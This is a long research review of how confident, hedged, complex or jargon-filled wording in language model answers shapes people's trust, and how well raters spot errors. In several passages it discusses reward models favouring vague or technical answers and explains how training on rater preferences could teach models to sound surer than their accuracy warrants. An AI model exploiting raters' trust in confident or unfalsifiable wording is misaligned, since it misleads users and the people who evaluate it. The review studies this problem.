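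They judged the participants' estimates in two ways. Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\big|$$

Here the $N$ estimates are sorted into $M$ bins of similar confidence. $|B_m|$ is the number of estimates in bin $m$, $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average, and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of the corresponding answers that were right. Suppose people give 90% to half of the answers, and 60% of those are right. They give 50% to the other half, and 50% of those are right. The error is then $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.15$. The other measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

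| Model and measure | Model's internal probabilities | People, default explanations | People, wording matched to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

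When 122 participants read the models' default explanations, they generally overestimated how often the models were right and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers included many that the models often got wrong in order to cover all levels of model confidence. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a large sample of trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment, so people with a fair idea of its usual accuracy would have overestimated it here. The choice of questions can't explain all of the overestimate, though, because PaLM 2 was about equally accurate on the selected questions and the full set, and people were worst calibrated on its answers. The experiment did not vary the wording of the explanations, so it does not show that confident wording caused either problem.

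The other 179 people took part in an experiment that did vary the wording. The models' responses were worded as not sure, somewhat sure or sure, at three lengths. The shortest responses gave no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Each question appeared about equally often in all nine versions, with different participants seeing different ones. Belief rose at each step from "not sure" to "sure" for all three models. The Bayes factors were above 100, so the data were more than 100 times as likely if the wording had an effect as if it had none. This is strong evidence of an effect, though the effect could still be small.

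Only the shortest versions kept the content fixed. For the longer ones, the model wrote a new explanation at each level of confidence, so the argument could change along with the tone. One question was about what two carts share after they collide and stick together. The correct answer is A, their velocity. GPT-3.5, told to be unsure and brief, wrote that it was not sure of A because the carts might have different velocities, then added that the correct answer was D. A reader could reasonably doubt A after reading that, whatever the tone. A further experiment with 81 people reduced this problem by having the model rewrite its default explanation in a more or less confident tone. The physics stayed almost word for word the same in the published example, and the experiment's overall results resembled those of the main one.

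People also gave higher estimates to long explanations than to short ones, and the lowest to the bare sentence, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare sentences). Length may therefore have added to the effect of tone in Hosking's experiment, where the cautious answers were shorter.

The table's last column shows the results when the wording matched the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this condition from the existing data by keeping only the estimates for which the participant had happened to see the matching wording. For GPT-3.5, that was "not sure" when the model's internal probability was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. They chose these cut-offs to get the best results from the same data, so the improvement looks somewhat larger than it would with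 new participants. But when they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, participants' estimates were still better than with default explanations, with a calibration error of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649.

People's sensitivity to wording can therefore help them when a model is not overconfident, even though it misleads them when the model is. In the multiple-choice experiments, however, participants' own answers did not become more accurate, since people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one.

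Most models do not match the confidence of their wording to their accuracy. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, converted the wording of models' answers into confidence scores and compared these with accuracy. On a set of hard factual questions, GPT-5 mini had a calibration error of 0.48, which fell to 0.34 when they told the model to hedge if it was uncertain.

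### Hedges on right and wrong answers

If wording changes belief regardless of content, people should also trust a correct answer less when it is hedged. The puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues comes closest to testing this with realistic messages. In the puzzle, a human instructor describes one of 24 similar-looking pieces, and a model picks a piece and places it where the instructor can't see it. The researchers showed recordings of such exchanges to 210 people in the UK and asked them to take the instructor's point of view, judge how likely it was that the model had picked the right piece, and say what they would do next. GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece in only 36% of these moves.

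Three groups of 42 people read the model's messages with an exact description of the chosen piece added. For one group, the researchers inserted hedges into about half of the messages about wrong moves. For another, they inserted a hedge wherever the model's uncertainty passed a threshold, which happened on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. The third group saw no added hedges. Average message length differed by less than two words across the groups.

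| Moves that received a hedge | Judged chance of being correct, without and with the hedge | Acceptance, without and with the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, chosen by the researchers | 63 → 46 | 59% → 34% |
| Wrong, chosen by the model's uncertainty | 62 → 52 | 57% → 41% |
| Correct, chosen by the model's uncertainty | 82 → 59 | 87% → 49% |

The researchers knew which moves were wrong and hedged only those. The hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 25 points, a statistically significant drop. Acceptance of correct moves in the same group fell only slightly, from 79% to 74%. Because those moves never carried a hedge, this result doesn't show how hedging affects acceptance of correct answers.

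When the model's uncertainty determined where hedges appeared, some appeared on correct moves, and acceptance of those moves fell by 38 points, more than it fell for the wrong moves. This result is based on only 13 moves, and the paper presents it as a description rather than a tested result, but it is what one would expect if people respond to the hedge itself. People in this group were no better at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who saw no hedges.

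Participants also didn't simply adopt the model's expressed confidence. When the model hedged on wrong moves, they rated it as sounding 50 points less confident but judged the move only 17 points less likely to be correct. They gave the doubt limited weight, perhaps because they could compare the description of the piece with the instruction. In the trivia game without answers, where they had nothing to compare, the gap in reliance between plain and hedged replies was 76 points.

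The hedge on a particular message may not explain the whole drop, either. People who saw the researchers' hedges also accepted fewer of the wrong moves that carried no hedge, 37% compared with 51% in the group that saw no hedges. They judged these unhedged moves 14 points less likely to be correct, a drop almost as large as for the hedged ones. Seeing a few hedges may have prompted people to read all the descriptions more carefully. Chance differences between the groups could also have contributed, because the group whose hedges followed the model's uncertainty accepted slightly more unhedged wrong moves than the group that saw no hedges.

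An earlier experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) also tested hedging, comparing a language model's confident answers with answers that opened with words like "I'm not sure". According to Poelitz and colleagues, hedging lowered users' confidence and agreement without improving accuracy. Tao and colleagues, however, cite the same experiment as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve accuracy. Both groups accept that hedging changes how much people rely on a model, but they disagree about whether it helps people decide.

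### From users to raters

The participants in these experiments came from Prolific, like the raters in Hosking's study, but they had a different task. They acted as users deciding whether to rely on an answer, and nobody paid them to search it for errors. The effect should be small or absent in ratings from people who look up every claim.

The experiments are more informative about raters who can't look everything up. Zhou and colleagues in effect asked people which answers they would check, and people chose the hedged ones about nine times out of ten. A rater with three minutes for two long answers might make the same choice. The rater would then be more likely to find errors in the hedged answer, even if they didn't particularly trust the confident one. None of these experiments tested this, because participants either only said whether they would look an answer up or were told not to.

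Feedback is another difference. Players of the scored trivia game learned after every round whether Marvin had been right, so they could notice that its confidence was unreliable. Initial trust in confident wording could last longer among raters who never learn which of their judgments were mistaken.

In the experiment by Park and colleagues, a confident tone reduced error reports without raising stated trust, so belief and error reports may not change together.

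## Why do people read confidence as a sign of accuracy, and when are they right to?

People read confidence as a sign of accuracy because in other people it often is one. Someone who knows the answer usually sounds surer than someone who is guessing, so a listener who can't check has good reason to believe the surer speaker. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. It misleads listeners when a source sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong, and they tend to notice only if someone shows them the errors. Tone also appeals to raters in a hurry because they can judge it immediately, while looking up a fact can take minutes.

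### Confidence and knowledge

Thomas and McFadyen proposed the heuristic in 1995 using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what several people do. As *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) explains, the heuristic assumes that people express confidence in proportion to the strength of their information, and that they find confident statements more persuasive than tentative ones. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that two people who behave this way reliably reach the best available decision if they want the same outcome.

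Suppose two friends are choosing between two restaurants. One has heard from her sister that the first is much better, and the other knows nothing about either. Both want a good meal together, so the uninformed friend should defer to her confident friend, even without an explanation. A customer would be foolish to defer to a used-car dealer in the same way. The dealer knows more about the car, but gains from sounding confident whether or not the car is good.

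To test the model, Pulford and colleagues had 56 students work in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a computer-made likeness of the suspect, like those police make from witness descriptions. In most rounds, one partner's likeness was good and the other's resembled none of the photographs. The partners could talk but not show each other their likenesses, and their pay depended on what both chose. In a pilot study, people with a good likeness had picked the right photograph 73% of the time, and people with a poor one 7% of the time. Their average confidence, calculated from the published figures, was about 63% and 37%. The better-informed people were more confident, as the model assumes, but the others were far more confident than they were accurate.

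Partners with better evidence tended to persuade the other, and the effect was much larger in a second experiment with geometric shapes. A third experiment found similar effects whether the partners met in person or exchanged typed messages. Raters who see only the text of an answer can therefore also treat confidence as a sign of accuracy, even without cues such as a steady voice or a firm gaze.

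Outside such tasks, confidence is a less reliable sign of accuracy. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite a study by Stephenson in which the correlation between confidence and accuracy, calculated separately for each person, averaged 0.48. They doubted that this result applies to eyewitnesses, who may feel that they ought to know because they were there. Confidence can also grow without new knowledge. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe a witness who hesitantly identifies a suspect, hears from the investigating officer that the choice was clearly right, and is sincerely sure of it by the time of the trial.

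People also tend to prefer sources that are more confident than their accuracy justifies. In three experiments, *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. In the version described in Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers estimated the chance that each of 24 stocks would rise. They always agreed on whether a stock was more likely to rise or fall, but the overconfident adviser gave more extreme estimates, such as 80% where the moderate adviser gave 65%. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser. In the last experiment, students also tended to think that this adviser had been right more often, although the two had identical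 records.

The students had some reason to prefer the overconfident adviser. Both advisers were right about 18 of the 24 stocks, and on those 18 the overconfident one's figure was closer to the outcome. A student who compared them stock by stock would have found the overconfident adviser closer three times in four. The students also seem to have had no money at stake, so they had little incentive to keep a careful tally.

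### How far should a confident tone raise belief?

A confident tone is informative only if the source sounds sure more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows by how much it should change a reader's mind:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{sure})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{sure})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{sure}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{sure}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

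The left side is the odds that an answer is right once the reader has noticed that it sounds confident. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the reader noticed. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much the confident tone should change those odds.

Suppose a source is right 70% of the time and sounds sure in 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 63 of the 70 right ones and 18 of the 30 wrong ones sound sure. Of the 81 answers that sound sure, 63 are right, so a confident tone should raise a reader's belief that an answer is right from 70% to about 78%.

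A reader used to careful human experts might assume that the source sounds sure in only 30% of its wrong answers. The likelihood ratio is then 3 instead of 1.5, and the same rule gives an 87.5% chance that a sure-sounding answer is right.

| Assumed habits of the source | Sounds sure when right | Sounds sure when wrong | Belief in a sure answer | Belief in a hedged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 90% | 60% | 78% | 37% |
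| Careful human expert | 90% | 30% | 87.5% | 25% |
| Always sounds sure | 100% | 100% | 70% | no hedged answers |

If the source always sounds sure, its tone carries no information, and the reader's belief should stay at 70%. A reader who treats that tone as if it came from the human expert will arrive at 87.5% again, which is 17.5 points too high.

Models that hardly ever hedge, such as those Poelitz and colleagues tested in their puzzle study, are close to this case. Suppose a source is right 70% of the time and hedges on one answer in 100, which is always wrong. Its confident answers are then right 70 times out of 99, or 70.7% of the time. A reader should treat the rare hedge as a strong sign of error, but can learn almost nothing from the confidence of the other 99 answers.

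By this standard, people do not always rely on tone too much. In the example, the odds of being right are six times as high for a sure answer as for a hedged one, whereas the hedges in the puzzle study lowered participants' average odds by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 3. Players of the trivia games relied on nearly all confident answers and hardly any hedged ones, which is not irrational in itself. For a player who believes that 78% of confident answers and 37% of hedged ones are right, it is the best policy under the rules of the scored game. Relying on tone becomes a problem when readers misjudge how often the source sounds sure but is mistaken.

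Some sources sound surer than others about everything, so comparing two sources requires a further adjustment. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, a study of how people combine advice with their own judgment, explains that, rationally, a difference in average confidence between two equally accurate people should not affect how much weight one gives the other's advice. The weight should depend on whether the speaker sounds surer than usual. A rater who sees one answer each from two unnamed models doesn't know how sure either one usually sounds.

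### When a confident source turns out to be wrong

When a listener catches a confident source in an error, the error is evidence that the source's confidence is unreliable. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested whether people take this into account in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. According to Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript. When the key witness made no visible mistake, students found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted doubt. When the witness got a time wrong by an hour and a half, they found the confident witness less credible than the uncertain one.

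In a second experiment, 103 people read conflicting testimony from two witnesses to a car accident and at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain witness more credible, although the mistake had nothing to do with the accident.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found much the same in two further experiments, published in 2008. They conclude that people treat confidence as a valid cue only until they get evidence of how well a source's confidence matches its accuracy.

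This seems to conflict with the work of Price and Stone, whose students saw how the stocks turned out and still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the difference lay in how easily people could judge the source's record. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their head and shoulders. An adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body then named a ten-pound range, with a confidence of either about 95% or about 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. They later rated the adviser's credibility on a five-point scale:

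| Adviser's record | About 95% confident | About 30% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Always wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped the accurate adviser a little, but it hurt the inaccurate one more. How far people moved their estimates towards the advice depended on whether the adviser had been right, and the adviser's confidence had no significant effect on it.

The second study, with 377 people, varied the feedback. Participants who got none rated the confident adviser as more credible than the cautious one (3.54 against 3.20). They also moved 93% of the way towards the confident adviser's estimates, compared with 60% for the cautious adviser's. The accuracy of the advice made no difference, since they had no way to check it.

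Feedback can therefore stop people from relying on the heuristic, but these experiments made unreliable confidence unusually easy to spot. An adviser who is 95% sure and wrong five times in a row soon looks unreliable, but readers have far fewer chances to notice overconfidence in a model that is right most of the time. To learn whether a source sounds sure in 30% or 60% of its wrong answers, a reader first has to find wrong answers, and finding ten takes about 33 checks at 70% accuracy.

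### Do people dislike uncertain advice?

Gaertig and Simmons (2018) argue in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* that people do not simply prefer certainty, so honest expressions of doubt need not always reduce trust in a source. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, they separated the adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice. Most participants forecast the results of sports games after reading advice that was always sound because it came from betting markets. The researchers varied the wording, and participants rated the advice and the adviser.

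The wordings and results come from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) and an economist's blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022). The table compares the ratings with those for a flat prediction such as "The Chicago Cubs will win this game."

| Wording | Rating |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think that…" | lower |
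| "…will probably win" | lower |
| "I am X% confident that…" | about the same |
| "There is a 57% chance that…" | higher |

Participants rated advisers lower for sounding unsure of themselves, but not for confidently describing an uncertain situation. When choosing between an adviser who made a definite prediction and one who gave an approximate probability, more than 80% chose the second.

In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested whether people also follow such advice. Their 12 studies had 17,615 participants, who each made a forecast and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that two football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total. In 11 of the 12 studies, people who saw the range followed the advice at least slightly more often, though the difference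 was not always statistically significant.

These findings fit the experiments with language models better than they first appear to. The hedges that lost the most trust there, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", express the same self-doubt that participants disliked in human advisers. The sports studies are weak support for the idea that a model could avoid this penalty by giving a probability instead, because they asked about results that nobody could know in advance. Giving a team a 57% chance of winning tonight may show that an adviser understands baseball, but saying "There is a 57% chance that it's Port Vila" when asked for the capital of Vanuatu only shows that the speaker doesn't know a settled fact. Rude (2023) predicted this split in a talk on expertise and forecasting, with exact answers more credible than ranges for things an expert could know, and less credible for chance events.

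Some people read high confidence as a bad sign. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers took a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise, but high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the context suggested that near-certainty was possible. Forecasters also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. That fits Bayes' rule, since a source's confidence is informative only if the source sometimes expresses doubt.

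### The cost of checking

The discussion so far assumes that readers judge a claim only by its tone and content. Raters can usually look the claim up too, and tone may affect their ratings by influencing whether they do.

Suppose that a rater thinks an answer is right with probability $p$. Without checking, the rater gives whichever verdict seems likelier and is wrong with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is smaller. If a wrong verdict costs the rater an amount $L$ and a search that settles the matter costs $c$, the search is worthwhile when

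$$\min(p,\,1-p)\times L > c$$

Suppose a wrong verdict is five times as bad as having to do a search, so a search is worthwhile when the risk of error exceeds 20%. A rater who knows the habits of the source in the example gives a confident answer a 78% chance of being correct. That leaves a 22% risk of a wrong verdict, so the rater searches. A rater who assumes the source has the habits of a human expert sees a risk of only 12.5% and accepts the answer unchecked. Both raters would still check a hedged answer. Because the second rater's estimate is off by about ten points, that rater catches none of the confident errors, while the first catches all of them.

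In paid rating work, $c$ is often large compared with $L$. At the typical hourly earnings in Hosking's experiment, three minutes of searching costs a rater 65p, more than the whole fee for a pair of answers. If nobody tells raters which verdicts were wrong or pays them less for those, they lose no money by being wrong, though they may feel guilty. A rater who thinks only of earnings would then never check, and would judge every answer by how it reads.

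The best evidence that confidence discourages checking comes from a third group of participants in the study by Sah and colleagues. Before each of the five photographs, they could give up one lottery ticket to learn afterwards how accurate the adviser had been. This was a large sacrifice, since an estimate could earn at most two tickets. People with the cautious adviser bought feedback 1.58 times on average, compared with 0.63 times for people with the confident adviser. The adviser's actual accuracy had no effect on how often people bought feedback.

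Confident advisers had more influence on people who couldn't get feedback, so tone changes belief even when checking plays no part. Tone also changes how much people check, since those who could buy feedback bought less of it when the adviser was confident. They did not rate the confident adviser as significantly more credible, so the drop in checking doesn't seem to require a belief that people are willing to state. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, error reports also fell without any rise in stated trust.

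The separation is not complete. People who could buy feedback still moved further towards the confident adviser's estimates (77% of the way, against 54% for the other adviser), so they may have believed this adviser more without saying so. All of that difference came from people who bought no feedback, while buyers were influenced equally by both advisers. This is consistent with checking removing the effect of tone, but participants chose whether to buy, and the buyers may have been more sceptical to begin with. The feedback also arrived after the final estimate, so buyers could only use it to judge the adviser in later rounds. A rater's search is more valuable because it can correct the current verdict.

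### When tone is a fair guide

Listeners can reasonably treat a confident tone as a sign of accuracy when a source's confidence varies with its knowledge, they know roughly how closely the two are related, and the source gains nothing by sounding surer than it is. For example, a patient who hears a familiar doctor hesitate has good reason to ask for a second opinion. In these conditions, a listener who can't check a claim would lose useful information by ignoring tone.

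Reading confidence as accuracy becomes a mistake when listeners apply habits learned from people to a source that sounds sure about everything. Thomas and McFadyen's condition that both sides want the same outcome may also fail. If developers train a model on ratings and raters favour confident answers, the model's tone will come to reflect what raters like. The rater is then more like a car dealer's customer than a friend choosing a restaurant.

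Judging accuracy from tone can spoil a rating even when the inference is perfectly judged. Tone can help someone decide whether to trust an answer, because that decision only requires the best available guess. But a developer who asks for a rating wants new information about whether the answer is true, and a rating based on tone adds nothing to what is already in the text.

Raters seldom find out that a confident answer they accepted was false. To tell them, the developer would have to do the time-consuming checking that they skipped. Developers can mix in some questions with known answers, but a rater who is corrected on one of these learns little about the next answer without knowing whether the same model wrote it.

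## Does complex or technical language hide errors too?

Complex language does not seem to hide factual errors from raters, though the evidence is thin. Hosking and colleagues tested it alongside the cautious and authoritative tones, and their results don't support their suspicion that it might hide errors. The suspicion was reasonable, since readers may take a writer who uses long words and technical terms for an expert and trust the content. Experiments on texts written by people have mixed results. Needlessly long words make a writer seem less intelligent, but irrelevant neuroscience or mathematics can make weak work look better.

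### Simple and complex answers

One hidden instruction to the models was to use only short words and simple language, as if talking to a child. Another was to use complex language, long words and technical terms, as if they were experts. The table gives the factuality results, with the last column calculated from the published figures.

| Instruction to the model | Rate reported by raters | Rate found by experts | Detection gap, in points | Raters' rate as a share of experts' rate |
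|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | −19.9 | 20% |
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | −16.1 | 21% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | −14.3 | 24% |

The gap between the number of errors experts found and the number raters reported is narrowest for complex answers, where it should be widest if difficult words hid errors. Raters reported almost the same number of errors whatever the wording, and the gap changed mainly because experts found fewer errors in the complex answers. Raters reported errors at between a fifth and a quarter of the experts' rate throughout, as they would if they caught a fixed share of errors. When tone varied, the raters' rate fell from 57% of the experts' rate for cautious answers to 9% for authoritative ones.

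The experts' percentages are consistent with factual errors in 15 of 60 simple answers and 11 of 59 complex ones. The gap is 5.6 points narrower for complex answers, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 15 points. Complex wording could therefore widen the gap by up to about ten points, and the experiment would probably not have detected it. The paper's statement that complex answers contain fewer factual errors rests on a difference of about four answers.

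Long words may also have caused the authors to miss errors during the expert checking, which would make the true gap for complex answers wider than the published one. Judging by the counts, hardly any simple or complex answers dropped out as refusals, so the two groups contain a similar mix of requests and models, which is an advantage over the comparison of tones.

Inconsistency errors follow the same pattern, but repetition does not. Experts found repetition in 1.7% of the simple answers and 15.2% of the complex ones, while raters reported it in 0.3% and 3.2%, so the gap between experts and raters widened from 1.3 to 12.1 points. Hosking and colleagues conclude that raters wrongly see complex answers as less repetitive. However, raters reported repetition about ten times as often in complex answers as in simple ones, and at about a fifth of the experts' rate in both. The comparison with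 baseline answers supports the conclusion better, because raters reported repetition in 3.2% of both baseline and complex answers, while experts found it three times as often in the complex ones (about nine answers against three). A complex answer can repeat a point in different technical terms, and a reader who only partly understands it may not notice.

### Why answers that seemed complex drew fewer error reports

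When Hosking and colleagues sorted the outputs by how complex raters thought they were, rather than by the instructions, raters reported somewhat fewer errors in the more complex ones. This relationship was weaker than the one for assertiveness, and it is hard to interpret because the same people rated both qualities on the same form, and the two ratings tended to rise and fall together. If raters overlook errors in assertive answers, and assertive answers also seem complex, then raters will report fewer errors in complex answers even if complexity itself has no effect.

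The figures for overall quality show how large this problem could be. Besides the correlation of 0.68 between rated assertiveness and quality, the paper reports one of 0.53 for rated complexity. Suppose that complexity has no link with quality except through assertiveness. In a linear model, the correlations then satisfy

$$r_{QC} = r_{QA} \times r_{AC}$$

where $Q$ is quality, $C$ is complexity and $A$ is assertiveness. A correlation of $0.53/0.68 \approx 0.78$ between the two ratings would account for the entire link between complexity and quality. The paper describes the two ratings as entangled but does not give their correlation, and it gives no coefficients for the link between complexity and error reports.

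As with rated assertiveness, a rater's general impression of an answer could have influenced both judgments. Comparing the instructions avoids this problem, because the authors decided which answers should be complex before anyone rated them. The table above is therefore better evidence than the correlation, despite its small samples.

### Jargon and vagueness in paired answers

People may dislike technical language even if it doesn't affect the errors they report. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people's preferences between paired answers with those of reward models. They built the pairs with Reber and colleagues' double-rewrite method. For the jargon pairs, GPT-4o added specialized terms to an ordinary answer, then rewrote the result in everyday words to make the plain version. In the paper's example, the plain version says that exercise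 "helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight", while the technical one uses the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

For the vagueness test, the model turned each answer into a broad overview that covered many aspects without detail, then rewrote the overview to go deeper into the most relevant aspect at about the same length. A vague answer can be fully assertive. "Exercise supports health" contains no hedges, but it gives a rater almost nothing to check. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models may have come to favour vague statements because raters penalize them less, since they are harder to prove false.

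To test jargon, the researchers used 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of different models. Three people recruited through Prolific judged each pair. The majority chose the jargon version in 20.9% of cases, which fits 19 of the 91 pairs that had a clear winner. Four reward models chose it 47.5% of the time on average. In the test of vague answers, the questions concerned research on language processing and often required specialist knowledge, so three of the paper's authors served as judges. The reward models chose the vague version in about 61% of pairs, far more often than these judges did.

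For both features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. This is about as bad as choosing at random. If a reward model picked the jargon version 47.5% of the time without any regard to what people preferred, it would disagree with them in

$$0.475 \times 0.791 + 0.525 \times 0.209 \approx 0.49$$

or 49% of pairs. A share of 47.5% doesn't show that reward models like jargon, however. On average they were nearly indifferent to something that people disliked. The human verdicts were also noisy. The published agreement rate implies that all three people agreed on only about a third of the jargon pairs, so a different three might have reversed some of the verdicts.

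The preference for plain wording is weak evidence about accuracy, since the study neither planted errors nor asked people to find them. The study also had GPT-4o simplify the plain version for non-experts, so people did not compare jargon with an ordinary answer. The instructions for changing length included a requirement to change nothing else, but those for jargon did not. In the exercise example, the technical version adds a claim about the breakdown of fat. Such changes in content may help explain why Hosking's raters, by contrast, gave slightly higher quality scores to answers written under the complex instruction.

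Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of the reward models' behaviour in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the dataset all four were trained on, treating its labels as human preferences. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, a slight advantage, although people clearly disliked jargon in the controlled pairs. The researchers suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers. In ordinary data, jargon may also accompany better content, or appear in answers to technical questions that call for it.

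A reward model can't distinguish between these reasons using only the record of choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 54.4% chance of winning corresponds to a reward lead of $\ln(0.544/0.456)$, or about 0.18, which is small but enough to decide every comparison between otherwise equal answers.

To correct the models, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the rejected answer, and trained the models to keep preferring the other one. After training against jargon, vagueness and excessive length together, the models chose the answer with jargon in just over 23% of pairs and the vague answer in 38.5%. Their average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by only about 0.9%. But the added examples always put jargon in the rejected answer, so they can't teach a model when a technical term is the right one.

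### Long words, brains and equations

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that using difficult language to impress readers usually backfires. In a survey of 110 Stanford students, 86.4% said they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. To test whether this works, he took excerpts from graduate school applications and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with the longest suitable entry in a thesaurus. Other students decided whether to admit each applicant and rated how sure they were. He combined these answers into a score from −7 to 7. The original excerpts averaged 0.67 and the most complex versions averaged −2.1.

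Clumsy substitutions could explain that result, so Oppenheimer also tried the reverse, replacing the long words in a dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers of the simplified version rated its author as more intelligent (4.80 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.26). In another experiment, people who read a harder translation of Descartes rated the author lower than people who read an easier one, even when they knew that Descartes had written the text.

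He attributes these results mainly to ease of reading. A font that was hard to read also lowered ratings of the author's intelligence. When low toner made the text faint, ratings went up, perhaps because readers saw an obvious cause for their difficulty and overcorrected for it. Defining the terms may not remove the difficulty. In *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, an experiment with 650 people, jargon made scientific texts harder to process even when the terms were defined.

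Oppenheimer's evidence is weaker than his confident conclusion suggests. He reports p-values below 0.05 for the admissions and Descartes experiments, but the printed test statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06. His readers also judged the writer rather than whether the text was true.

Weisberg and colleagues (2008) found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological phenomena made bad explanations more satisfying but had no effect on good ones, according to the review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*. According to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, they gave the explanations to 81 novices. The good explanations supplied a mechanism, while the bad ones only restated the result in other words. Half of each kind contained the irrelevant neuroscience.

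Of the experiments on human texts, this one comes closest to showing that technical language hides a fault, because a circular explanation is bad whatever words it uses. But the effect may not come from difficult words. The same review reports that in follow-up work by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, the effect did not depend on jargon or on the length of the explanation, so mentioning the brain in plain language may be enough to produce it.

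Mathematics can impress readers in a similar way. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two pieces of research from their abstracts, on a scale from 0 to 100. At the end of one abstract, chosen at random, he added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper. It made no sense there, but raised the rating by 4.7 points on average. The effect depended on the reader's field:

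| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

General experience of reading research did not weaken the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

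### What could reconcile these results?

One explanation is that technical language helps a text when readers think it explains something. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) found across nine experiments with 6,698 participants that jargon could make explanations more satisfying while making them harder to understand. They conclude that laypeople assume the jargon fills gaps in the explanation.

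This fits the earlier experiments fairly well. The bad explanations in the neuroscience study had an obvious gap, and readers could suppose the neuroscience filled it. The good explanations had no such gap, and adding neuroscience did not improve their ratings. Oppenheimer's long synonyms only made statements harder to read, so readers had little reason to think they had gained anything. The technical answers in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues may have failed for the same reason, since the plain versions made much the same points and people could compare the two side by side.

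Expertise probably matters as well, because a specialist can see when a technical addition explains nothing. Eriksson recounts that neuroscience experts rated explanations with the irrelevant material no higher than those without it, and sometimes lower. His own results suggest that mathematical training has a similar effect, but people who choose to study mathematics may differ from others in ways unrelated to training. Expertise could also make jargon more persuasive. Oppenheimer points out that specialists find their own jargon easy to read, and may take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider.

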